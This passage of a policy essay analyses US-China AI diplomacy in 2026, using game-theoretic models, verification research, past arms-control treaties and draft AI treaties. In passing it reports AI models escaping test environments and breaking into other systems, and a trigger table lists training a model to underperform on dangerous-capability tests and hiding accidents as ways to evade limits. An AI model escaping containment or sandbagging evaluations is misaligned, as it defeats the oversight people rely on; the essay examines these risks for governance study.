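On November 10, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue. He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 and also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan. There is no clear public sign that a separate round of AI talks took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more about AI's risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no session of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for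 November. The trade talks are better documented. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13.

If the Shenzhen meeting was the November round, its main result was a promise about weapons. Bessent said on November 20 that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting contains nothing so specific, and neither government has explained how the promise would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

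The promise also has little to do with the break-ins, since a company's model can escape from its test environment even if a general personally approves every strike. And it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Bessent presented this as an advantage, saying that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect the agreement.

### The race continued

In the same week, on November 16, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Washington had been easing such controls in the spring, including those on Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing,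 and what they left unresolved*.

China had proposed controls of its own on October 16. The draft covers exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls could therefore serve safety as well as rivalry, and the draft alone doesn't show which mattered more to Beijing.

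The companies kept releasing better models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July and had reached GPT-6.2 by November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, about two months after Amodei announced his slowdown. A company can slow down and still release new models, so these releases don't prove that Anthropic failed to slow down. But outsiders, including Anthropic's rivals, can't easily tell how fast it would otherwise have gone.

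Slowing down would also be very expensive. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

His administration had already held models back, though. In the two months before the pacing letter, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. Officials acted because of the models' capabilities, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The restrictions controlled who could use the models rather than how fast companies developed the next ones, which suits a government that wants to win as well as one worried about safety.

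### Payoffs or only words

The incidents changed some payoffs for companies. Developers now know that if they let a model escape, they may have to stop training, explain themselves in public and answer to regulators. This gives every company a reason to improve its containment, but it does less to discourage companies from racing with better containment in place.

The incident channel is the most substantial result between the two governments. It could prevent a disaster if an escaped American model broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing mistook this for an attack. But like the hotline, it doesn't reduce the reward for beating the other side.

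Making a race safer can also make it more attractive. In the opening example, where a catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 10, the two sides are playing chicken. A mutual race is worth 0 to each and carries a 20% risk of disaster, while giving way while the other side races is worth 0.5. Suppose that 30% of the danger in a mutual race comes from mistaking accidents for attacks, and that a perfect channel removes it. The risk falls to 14% and a mutual race is now worth 0.6, so neither side has a reason to give way any more and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

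Whether the channel helps therefore depends on what would have happened without it. If both sides would have raced anyway, it cuts the risk from 20% to 14%. If one would have given way, the risk without it would have been only 5%. Since both countries are racing in late 2026 and neither looks ready to give way, the channel is probably worth having.

Leaders' beliefs may have changed more than their actions. In May, the main stated worry was that the wrong people would get hold of AI. Xi has now said at two summits that AI must stay under human control, and Bessent has negotiated with Beijing about systems that escape it. Each government has heard the other acknowledge the danger, which is the beginning of the common knowledge that Abraham and colleagues considered necessary for restraint.

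But a government can accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that it should go faster. When Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the interview on November 20, four American companies had just admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems. He was still most worried about China's models, which he called "dangerous" and said attackers were already using. He said the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead. This is Tan's saviour premium, in which a player races because it thinks its rival's AI is less safe than its own.

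## When to make an agreement

By December 2026 the United States and China had promised to tell each other about AI incidents, but neither had promised to develop AI more slowly. Whether it is too early for a bigger agreement depends on what the two countries would have to do under it. Some agreements can hold while both countries are racing, but others will probably fail until both fear the race.

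### Three kinds of agreement

In an exchange of information, governments tell each other about accidents, risks or safety methods, which the new incident channel is supposed to allow. In an agreement to prepare, they build what a later slowdown would need, such as inspection equipment and records of who owns which chips, without slowing down yet. The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for this kind of agreement. A limit on capability restricts what anyone may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text for such a limit.

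Exchanging information is a separate game from the race. Suppose an American model escapes and breaks into Chinese computers, and there is a 30% chance that China mistakes this for an attack and retaliates, in which case the United States would lose 10. If the United States stays silent, it expects to lose 3. If it would lose only 1 by reporting the accident, it should report, whether or not China reports its own accidents. That is a harmony game, so the exchange can continue during an all-out race. But if the report would expose a secret worth 4, the United States will stay silent, as the Soviet Union did after Sverdlovsk.

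Inspectors can't easily fix this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that a government can often check that the information it receives is true, but may find it impossible to check that nothing is missing. The paper adds that governments have failed to report consistently to the World Health Organization during major health emergencies. Under an information agreement, governments will therefore mostly share what they already have some reason to share.

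Preparing for an agreement is an assurance game with a small stake. In the earlier assurance game, where a catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 10, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and a mutual race is worth 0. Suppose the two countries may one day face that game, but will trust each other enough to stop racing only if both have already built inspection tools, which lowers each country's payoff by 0.1. Building the tools together raises each country's expected payoff if there is more than about a 3% chance that both will want a deal. A country that drops out avoids the 0.1 loss but gains no lead in AI.

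A limit on capability is much harder to sustain. The countries must be in either an assurance game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma with inspections fast enough to catch cheating. No court can force the United States or China to obey a treaty, so the main penalty for breaking a limit is that the other side starts racing too. That threat deters cheating only if a mutual race is clearly worse than mutual restraint.

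Suppose two countries face a repeated dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If the danger seems slight and a mutual race is worth 2.8, a country keeps to the limit only if δ, the weight it gives to the next round, is at least 0.83. The threshold falls to 0.5 if greater danger lowers the value of a mutual race to 2, and to 0.25 if it lowers the value to 0. Once a mutual race is worth 3 or more, the threat of one no longer deters a country from breaking the limit, which is why Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the risk is low. Preparation doesn't depend on this threat, so it can start years before a limit would hold.

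### The case for acting early

Companies and countries give up less if they make an agreement early. A company loses no customers if a treaty bans a system that nobody has built, and a leading country sacrifices less by stopping now than it would if it expected to reach decisive capability soon.

Governments also know less about who will benefit from the rules. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), the political scientist Oran Young uses the term "veil of uncertainty" for conditions that make it hard to predict how an institution will affect one's interests over time. He takes the idea from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. He distinguishes it from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know their own place in society. Washington and Beijing know where they stand today, but not which of them will be ahead when a rule starts to matter. Each therefore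 has a reason to want a rule it could accept whether it is ahead or behind.

Suppose an agreement between two countries would produce benefits of 10 a year. One version gives 6 to whichever country is ahead in AI and 4 to the other, and a second version does the reverse. If the countries are equally likely to lead, each expects 5 a year from either version, so they have no reason to argue over which to choose. If everyone knows the United States will lead, the choice of version is worth 2 a year to each side.

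The United States and China can already guess which of them is likely to lead. The United States has far more computing power, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that US models are about seven months ahead. If the United States has an 80% chance of leading, the choice between versions of the agreement is worth 1.2 a year, which is less than 2 but still enough to argue over.

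As AI matures, a big lead can also go from helping an agreement to preventing one. In Stafford and Trager's model, while everyday AI brings only small benefits, a leader far enough ahead can persuade the laggard not to compete. Once everyday AI is valuable and the final prize is large, the countries can avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough behind to make the leader want a deal. More than a billion people now use AI, so the second case seems closer to the present.

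### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Negotiators drafting an AI treaty in 2020 would probably not have thought of agents that break out of their test environments.

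Dario Amodei makes a similar argument about domestic law. He wants governments to require transparency first and use what they learn to write stricter rules later, because premature rules could turn into "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* replies that his own forecast leaves no time for this. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years, so stricter rules would have to pass much faster than SB 53 did. A treaty would probably take longer, since two rival governments have to accept it.

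An early deal could also be hard to reach because each side may hold out for better terms. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation in two phases, with states first agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier, as in the repeated games described earlier. But the terms will also matter for longer, so each side has more reason to delay.

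In the example, suppose the United States is certain to lead and any deal will end in ten years. If China accepts the version that favours the leader, it gets 4 a year, or 40 in total. If it holds out for a year and then gets the version that favours China, it gets 6 a year for nine years, or 54. If the deal would end in two years instead, China would get 8 by accepting and 6 by holding out. The United States can make the same calculation about accepting the version that favours China, and while both hold out, neither gets anything.

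Holding out is worthwhile here if the deal has more than three years to run. If the United States has only an 80% chance of leading, the threshold rises to about 4.7 years, and at 50% holding out is never worthwhile. Uncertainty about who will lead therefore removes much of the problem Fearon describes. This is a good reason to bargain over the terms early, even if the limits start later.

Negotiators can also leave some questions open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments could similarly agree now on which body will write the technical rules for AI, and let it write them when it knows more. That eases Collingridge's dilemma, though it doesn't help if the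 danger comes from something the treaty doesn't cover.

### How long inspections take to build

Harack and colleagues estimate which kinds of agreement countries could verify today, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
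| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

Limits on capability depend mainly on rules for data centres. Harack and colleagues think countries could verify such rules "within a few years" if they tried hard. Engineers might need only several months to design and install separate monitoring devices, for example on the network that connects the chips. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and data centres would have to replace many old ones.

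A device that can be installed quickly may still be easy to fool. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that cheats could probably get around both chip features and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds that most of the methods are not technologically mature.

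These lead times run from the start of serious work, so they don't shrink just because time passes. Harack and colleagues wrote of "a few years" in July 2025, and Harack (2026) still used the phrase in *AI Verification* nine months later.

There has been some progress on verification. Harack describes a pilot in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and then ran it on private data without revealing the data to each other. He thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today, but he wouldn't rely on it to keep out American or Chinese hackers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, traces the field back to 2020. In the summer of 2026, Amodo was building its pilot system on one rack of Nvidia chips, while the largest data centres have thousands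 of racks.

### A window that can close

Suppose it takes three years to build inspections that both sides trust. In year two, both governments become worried enough to accept a limit. In year four, decisive capability is so close that each side acts preemptively for fear that the other will.

If work on inspections starts now, they will be ready in year three, and the countries will have one year to make a deal. If work starts in year two, when the governments become worried, the inspections will be ready in year five, a year too late. The work has to start before the end of year one to leave any time for a deal.

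| Years to build inspections | Governments worried from year | Preemption from year | Window if work starts now | Window if work starts when governments are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 year | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | None | None |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 months | None |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | None | None |

Waiting does little harm if simple devices are good enough, as in the second row. In the last row, even an early start doesn't help, because the governments become worried only after preemption has begun. Better evidence of the danger would help more in that case than better inspections.

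Bargaining takes time too. If the governments in the first row need 18 months to negotiate after they become worried, the window shrinks from a year to six months, and if they need two years it disappears. The partial nuclear test ban took five years to negotiate. A negotiation that slow would miss every window in the table unless it started before the governments were worried.

Nobody knows when preemption would take over. Suppose it is equally likely to happen at any time between year two and year six. If inspections take three years to prepare and work starts now, there is a 75% chance that they will be ready first. Each year of delay lowers that chance by 25 percentage points.

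Hendrycks and Khoja expect the most dangerous period to begin with fully autonomous research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI research to be fully automated by 2028. METR used a simple model to estimate that more than 99% of research tasks would be automated in 2032. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a three-year programme that starts in January 2027 would finish at least a year too late under the company leaders' forecast, but at least two years early under METR's.

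People who trust the companies should therefore put most of their effort into measures that take months, such as monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. People who trust METR instead have time for better tools, but only if somebody starts building them soon.

Some preparations could undermine others. IFP recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre and use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. It also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. A longer lead could allow more time for safety, but it would also make it clearer which country each rule in an agreement favours. Beijing might also suspect that Washington wanted to win rather than reach a deal.

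### Agreements that wait for a trigger

Governments could agree now to a limit that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. IFP proposes such an "if-then" policy for automated AI research. Experts would set thresholds for the riskiest activities, and if companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI.

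IFP points out that such thresholds could let people with different forecasts agree without first persuading each other. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of value if a limit took effect. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that AI will ever reach the threshold, its expected loss from signing is 0.5 units, which a small concession elsewhere could offset. A government that thinks the chance is 60% gets protection in the case it fears.

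A trigger also avoids the problem that limits aren't self-enforcing while the danger seems low, because the limits don't apply until the trigger goes off. But it has to go off at the right time, which is between years two and four in the first example. The countries will still be tempted to race if it goes off too early, and they may already be preparing to strike if it goes off too late.

| Possible trigger | Strength | Weakness | How to avoid setting it off |
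|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Inspectors can measure it | Better methods make the same computing power more dangerous | Divide the training between several sites or projects |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Close to the danger | Outsiders can't easily see it | Keep people nominally in charge |
| Score on a test of dangerous abilities | Measures the danger directly | Tests miss some abilities | Train the model to do badly on the test |
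| Serious accident | Hard to ignore | May come too late | Hide it or call it minor |
| Date | Impossible to dispute | Has no connection to the danger | Race as hard as possible beforehand |

Finke studies the opposite question, when to relax a limit already in force, but finds the same difficulty, which is that the conditions that best capture the danger tend to be the hardest to verify. Measurements of AI progress already conflicted in August 2026. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggested its Mythos models had started a faster trend in AI progress, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. If a treaty had used faster progress as its trigger, its parties could have disagreed about whether it was in force.

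Someone would have to settle such disputes. Finke considers a council of experts, but governments might rank the dangers differently or be more or less cautious than the council, and would then see its decisions as a threat to their sovereignty. He recommends setting up a new organisation when the agreement begins and giving it a fixed period to specify the conditions. The same approach could work for a trigger, as long as the period ends before the window closes.

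The governments could also keep the decision for themselves. Harack and colleagues see two dangers in shared emergency powers over AI. A country that could use them alone might do so to cripple a rival, and if several countries had a veto, the powers might almost never be used.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each of two governments would recognise a real danger half the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the other.

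| Who can set off the limit | Real dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments together | 25% | 1% |
| Either government alone | 75% | 19% |
| Any two out of the governments and an equally reliable expert panel | 50% | About 3% |

Compared with a mutual veto, the panel doubles the share of real dangers caught and adds few false alarms. But the governments wouldn't be neutral judges. The one that was winning would probably be slower to recognise the danger, so the panel's vote would often decide the outcome.

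Even with a fair judge, companies and governments would be tempted to stay just below the trigger. If the trigger were in the right place, that would be a success, because the agreement is meant to stop them short of dangerous AI. It would be a problem if they kept the measurement low while the danger rose. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy the wording of any condition that would free them from a limit, regardless of the condition's purpose. They would have the same motive to avoid meeting a condition that would impose a limit. Harack suggests keeping some of the tests secret so that developers can't prepare a model to pass them.

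Governments could also introduce the limit in stages. If crossing a single threshold costs a company 10 and disguising its progress costs 2, the company will disguise its progress. If the same limit arrives in ten steps that cost 1 each, disguising a step costs 2 and saves only 1. This works only if the company has to hide each step separately, since a single trick that hid all ten could still cost less than the steps combined.

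A country that crosses a line set by a treaty loses nothing unless its rival notices and responds, whereas the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments lost money automatically. If both countries stop just below the line, each is only one step from crossing it, so inspectors have to detect that step before a country completes it.

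## Whether institutions built early survive rising stakes

Governments agree on a rule most easily while little depends on it. By the time the rule matters, breaking it may be worth far more than when they signed.

To keep a country in an agreement, an institution has to cover the gap between T, the payoff from racing alone, and R, the payoff from mutual restraint. If leaving costs more than T minus R, the country stays, provided it expects its rival to stay too. The table applies this to the opening example, with a lone racer's risk at 0.05:

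| T before losses | Loss from a catastrophe | T | R | Cost of leaving needed to hold the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

An institution that imposes a penalty of 2 for leaving fails in the second row but holds in the third, where the prize is the same and the danger is greater.

### What makes leaving expensive

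Money already spent on an institution shouldn't affect a government's decision to stay, because leaving won't bring it back, but a country that leaves also loses what the money bought. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A country that left a similar system for AI would no longer be able to use it to monitor rivals' data centres, and would lose the help of trained inspectors and lawyers who know how to settle disputes that might otherwise end the agreement.

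Domestic law can slow a country's exit from a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to make its bans part of their criminal law. But this protection is limited, since American presidents withdrew the United States from two nuclear treaties without a vote in Congress.

Leaving an agreement also damages a country's reputation, which makes its next agreement harder to get. In Forethought's essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the researcher Fin Moorhouse points out that reputation and sanctions stop mattering if a country can gain decisive capability by breaking its word. These deterrents could therefore fail just when a country has the most to gain by leaving.

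The speed of change matters as much as the strength of the institution. Suppose a member would lose 8 by leaving, and the gain from breaking the rule starts at 1 and doubles every year. The gain matches the loss after three years, and doubling the institution's strength, so that leaving means losing 16, adds only one more year. If the gain grows by 10% a year instead, the institution lasts about 22 years, and doubling its strength adds about another seven.

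### Antarctica and outer space

In 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military activity, lets members inspect each other's stations, and sets aside the territorial claims of seven countries. Argentina and Britain, whose claims overlap, both stayed in the treaty when they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

When interest in Antarctic minerals grew, the members of the Antarctic Treaty first negotiated rules for mining. Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. The treaty has therefore survived a rise in the stakes, but only a small one, because nobody has found a way to make money by mining under the ice. AI already earns its developers a great deal, so governments can't now agree on it as they did on Antarctica.

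The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon and planets. Neither superpower gave up much, because missiles on the ground could already deliver their warheads. As space became more useful, governments mostly stayed in the treaty and looked for gaps. In 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could carry a warhead through part of an orbit, and the United States accepted that this didn't break the treaty. In 2015 the US Congress gave Americans the right to own what they mine in space, which the treaty doesn't clearly allow or forbid. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which would be a much more serious breach, but Russia denied it.

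An AI treaty would have even more gaps. People can agree on what counts as an orbit, but not on what counts as superintelligence.

### Hidden programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union

Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the sites Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site the agency had been visiting for years. In 1997 the agency's board approved stronger inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 countries have brought it into force.

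An institution can become stronger after a failure, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Its members already had an inspectorate to improve, and most of them feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted their own. The treaty was less effective at restraining countries that badly wanted the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

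The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement. The NPT let five nuclear powers keep their weapons, and those powers help enforce it on everyone else. An AI deal between the United States and China would have to restrain the same countries that enforce it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no inspections. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed germ weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It was violating the treaty when anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk. In 2001, after more than six years of talks on adding inspections, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American government and company secrets.

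AI inspectors would face the same objection. But at present a secret AI programme would be easier to find than a secret germ laboratory, because the largest AI projects need huge data centres, while a germ laboratory fits inside an ordinary building. The more useful lesson is that countries that put off inspections may never add them.

### Three nuclear treaties that ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that neither superpower could hope to survive a nuclear war. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, and President George W. Bush wanted defences against smaller countries such as North Korea. He gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

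The notice period meant that the United States couldn't gain a secret head start by leaving. It left because it preferred no limits on either side to limits on both, which means P was better than R. Inspections can't solve a game with these preferences, which is called deadlock.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 failed in a different way. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspections continued for 13 years, until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from 2008 onwards, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. China had never joined and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned, so the treaty also limited only two of the three countries that were by then competing.

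New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, had an expiry date. The two countries could extend it only once, for five years, and did so in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

These treaties were in force for about 30, 31 and 15 years, all longer than the ten years proposed in Plan A, so an AI agreement could be useful even if it eventually failed. However, all three treaties left each side with thousands of warheads, so Aschenbrenner's worry about a sudden breakout applies much more to AI.

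### The case against fixing rules early

Some institutions could also be too strong, a worry William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If two countries had a treaty enforced by AI systems that neither could overrule, the treaty might last indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. A world government with no outside competitors could keep its first constitution for an extremely long time.

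An early treaty could preserve a bad definition of danger. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is easy to write down, but MIRI's draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that required about 243 times as much computing power when the treaty was signed.

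An institution built early could also preserve one side's advantage. Under the NPT, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear powers. An AI treaty that let existing leaders keep their best models would seem similar to everyone else, and those left behind would have a reason to break it once they could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see reasons for governments not to wait. Treaties take years to negotiate, and some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. They argue that each of two rivals should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. They suggest norms for rights to space resources that are temporary or take effect only after a specified event.

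Moorhouse's later essay develops this into a reply to people who want to put off all lasting agreements. He supposes that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and that the winner of the race will control 10,000 and the loser 1. Each country values every tenfold increase equally. A 50% chance of winning is then worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each country 5,000.

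The range of deals both sides would accept shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, the gamble is worth about 4,000 units to it, so it would still accept an even split. At 95% the gamble is worth about 6,300, so it would demand more than half, and once it has won it has no reason to share.

The same numbers suggest that an even split agreed at even odds could survive a large shift in power. Suppose a country that breaks the deal restarts the race and ends up with either 10,000 units or 1. Breaking the deal is worthwhile only if the country is more than about 92% sure of winning, because it would risk almost everything to double what it has. If the loser could also destroy half of the winner's gains, even a country certain of victory would gain nothing by breaking the deal.

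All this depends on governments caring much less about their second 5,000 units than their first. A government that valued every unit equally would see no benefit in splitting. Moorhouse is also unsure that anyone could enforce such a deal, though he is more hopeful than not. He suggests the two countries could grow in step, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms. But he warns a country might secretly build up the technology it needed to break away.

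### What flexibility costs

Negotiators can guard against bad early rules by making them easier to change, but the same flexibility can help a government back out of its commitments.

| Design choice | Problem it guards against | What it costs in credibility | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | Rules that no longer fit | An unhappy member can reopen the whole bargain | Antarctic Treaty, after 30 years |
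| Expiry date | Giving up too much for too long | Members may start racing before the end | New START |
| Adjustable threshold | A wrong definition of danger | Members can't be sure what they will have to obey | MIRI's draft |
| Right to withdraw | Being trapped in a bad deal | A rival may leave when the rule matters most | ABM Treaty |
| Shared benefits | Resentment of the leader | The supplier can stop supplying | Civilian nuclear technology under the NPT |

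A review date seems the easiest of these to adopt. Moorhouse thinks the one in the Antarctic Treaty may have made agreement possible, since the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Members could call for a review after 30 years, but none did.

Expiry dates are riskier. Moorhouse suggests a deal that covers only resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with talks near the end of that period on what follows. But whichever country is stronger by then will demand better terms. If both expect this, they may race to become stronger, and the deal could break down before it expires.

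The NPT offers a compromise. Its initial 25-year term let members see how it worked before they agreed in 1995, without a vote, to make it permanent. With AI, a trial period that long could outlast the contest, while a trial of two or three years might end just as decisive capability began to look achievable.

Shared benefits are the only item in the table that can strengthen an agreement as the stakes rise, because they can grow along with the prize. This works only if a country loses the benefits when it leaves the agreement. A country can keep a copy of an AI model it has received, but it can be cut off if it rents access through a monitored data centre.

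### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses most of these devices. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for runs above 10²². Governments would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored buildings and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and hold a review every three years.

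A technical body could propose new thresholds as methods improved. Its director-general could impose urgent changes immediately, but they would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved them. The authors think requiring consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

It would also make the limits hard to tighten. If the ban on research stopped two thirds of the usual progress in methods, a legal training run would still become three times as powerful between reviews. Either country could block a lower threshold, and leaving the threshold unchanged would gradually loosen the agreement. A better default might be a threshold that fell every year unless both countries voted to keep it, though governments would be more reluctant to sign that.

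The veto causes a bigger problem for enforcement. The draft lets members request surprise inspections of suspicious sites, but the Council has to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft's formal process would therefore be weakest against the two countries that matter most. Each would still have inspectors at declared data centres, its own spies and the right to act alone, and those might be enough to find a large secret project.

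The agreement would have no end date. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or military strikes. The authors say these terms go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties.

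Such terms deliberately make open withdrawal almost pointless for a country that wants to race, but they also make cheating more attractive by comparison. A country could announce its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and keep its missiles, but one that wanted to leave this agreement would do better to hide some chips and say nothing. The authors acknowledge that penalties didn't stop North Korea. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the agreement's text.

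Members could buy AI chips and use existing AI under supervision, while outsiders would face export bans. This gives smaller countries a good reason to join. The United States has much less reason to, since it already has the chips and, as the authors admit, would lose its technological lead. They say the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet, and describe how governments could build up to it in stages.

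### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations, by contrast, has started with institutions that restrict nobody. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments adopted the resolution that August without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*. A General Assembly draft from July 2025 confined both bodies to non-military AI, which would exclude much of what Washington and Beijing fear from each other.

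Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel published its first findings on July 1, 2026, and warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Less than a week later, more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first dialogue in Geneva. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that their statements offered very little on how to keep AI from threatening peace or security. Governments also disagreed about the place of human rights. The most promising theme was access to AI technology, which suggests that shared benefits could hold this institution together.

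The two bodies forbid nothing, so no government can gain by breaking their rules, and rising stakes alone are unlikely to destroy them. The same is true of the US–China incident channel. A more likely failure is that governments stop listening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that scientific bodies lose authority and wither if they can't balance independence from governments with political support.

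That support already looks less solid. On November 25, 2026, a General Assembly committee passed a draft resolution on AI governance over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) puts the count at 79 in favour and 57 against, with 47 abstentions. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reports that Russia proposed the text, which supports the work of the panel and the dialogue. Some countries may have been voting against the sponsor or the wording, so the result doesn't prove that they want to abandon either body, but it does show that the easy agreement of 2025 lasted only 15 months.

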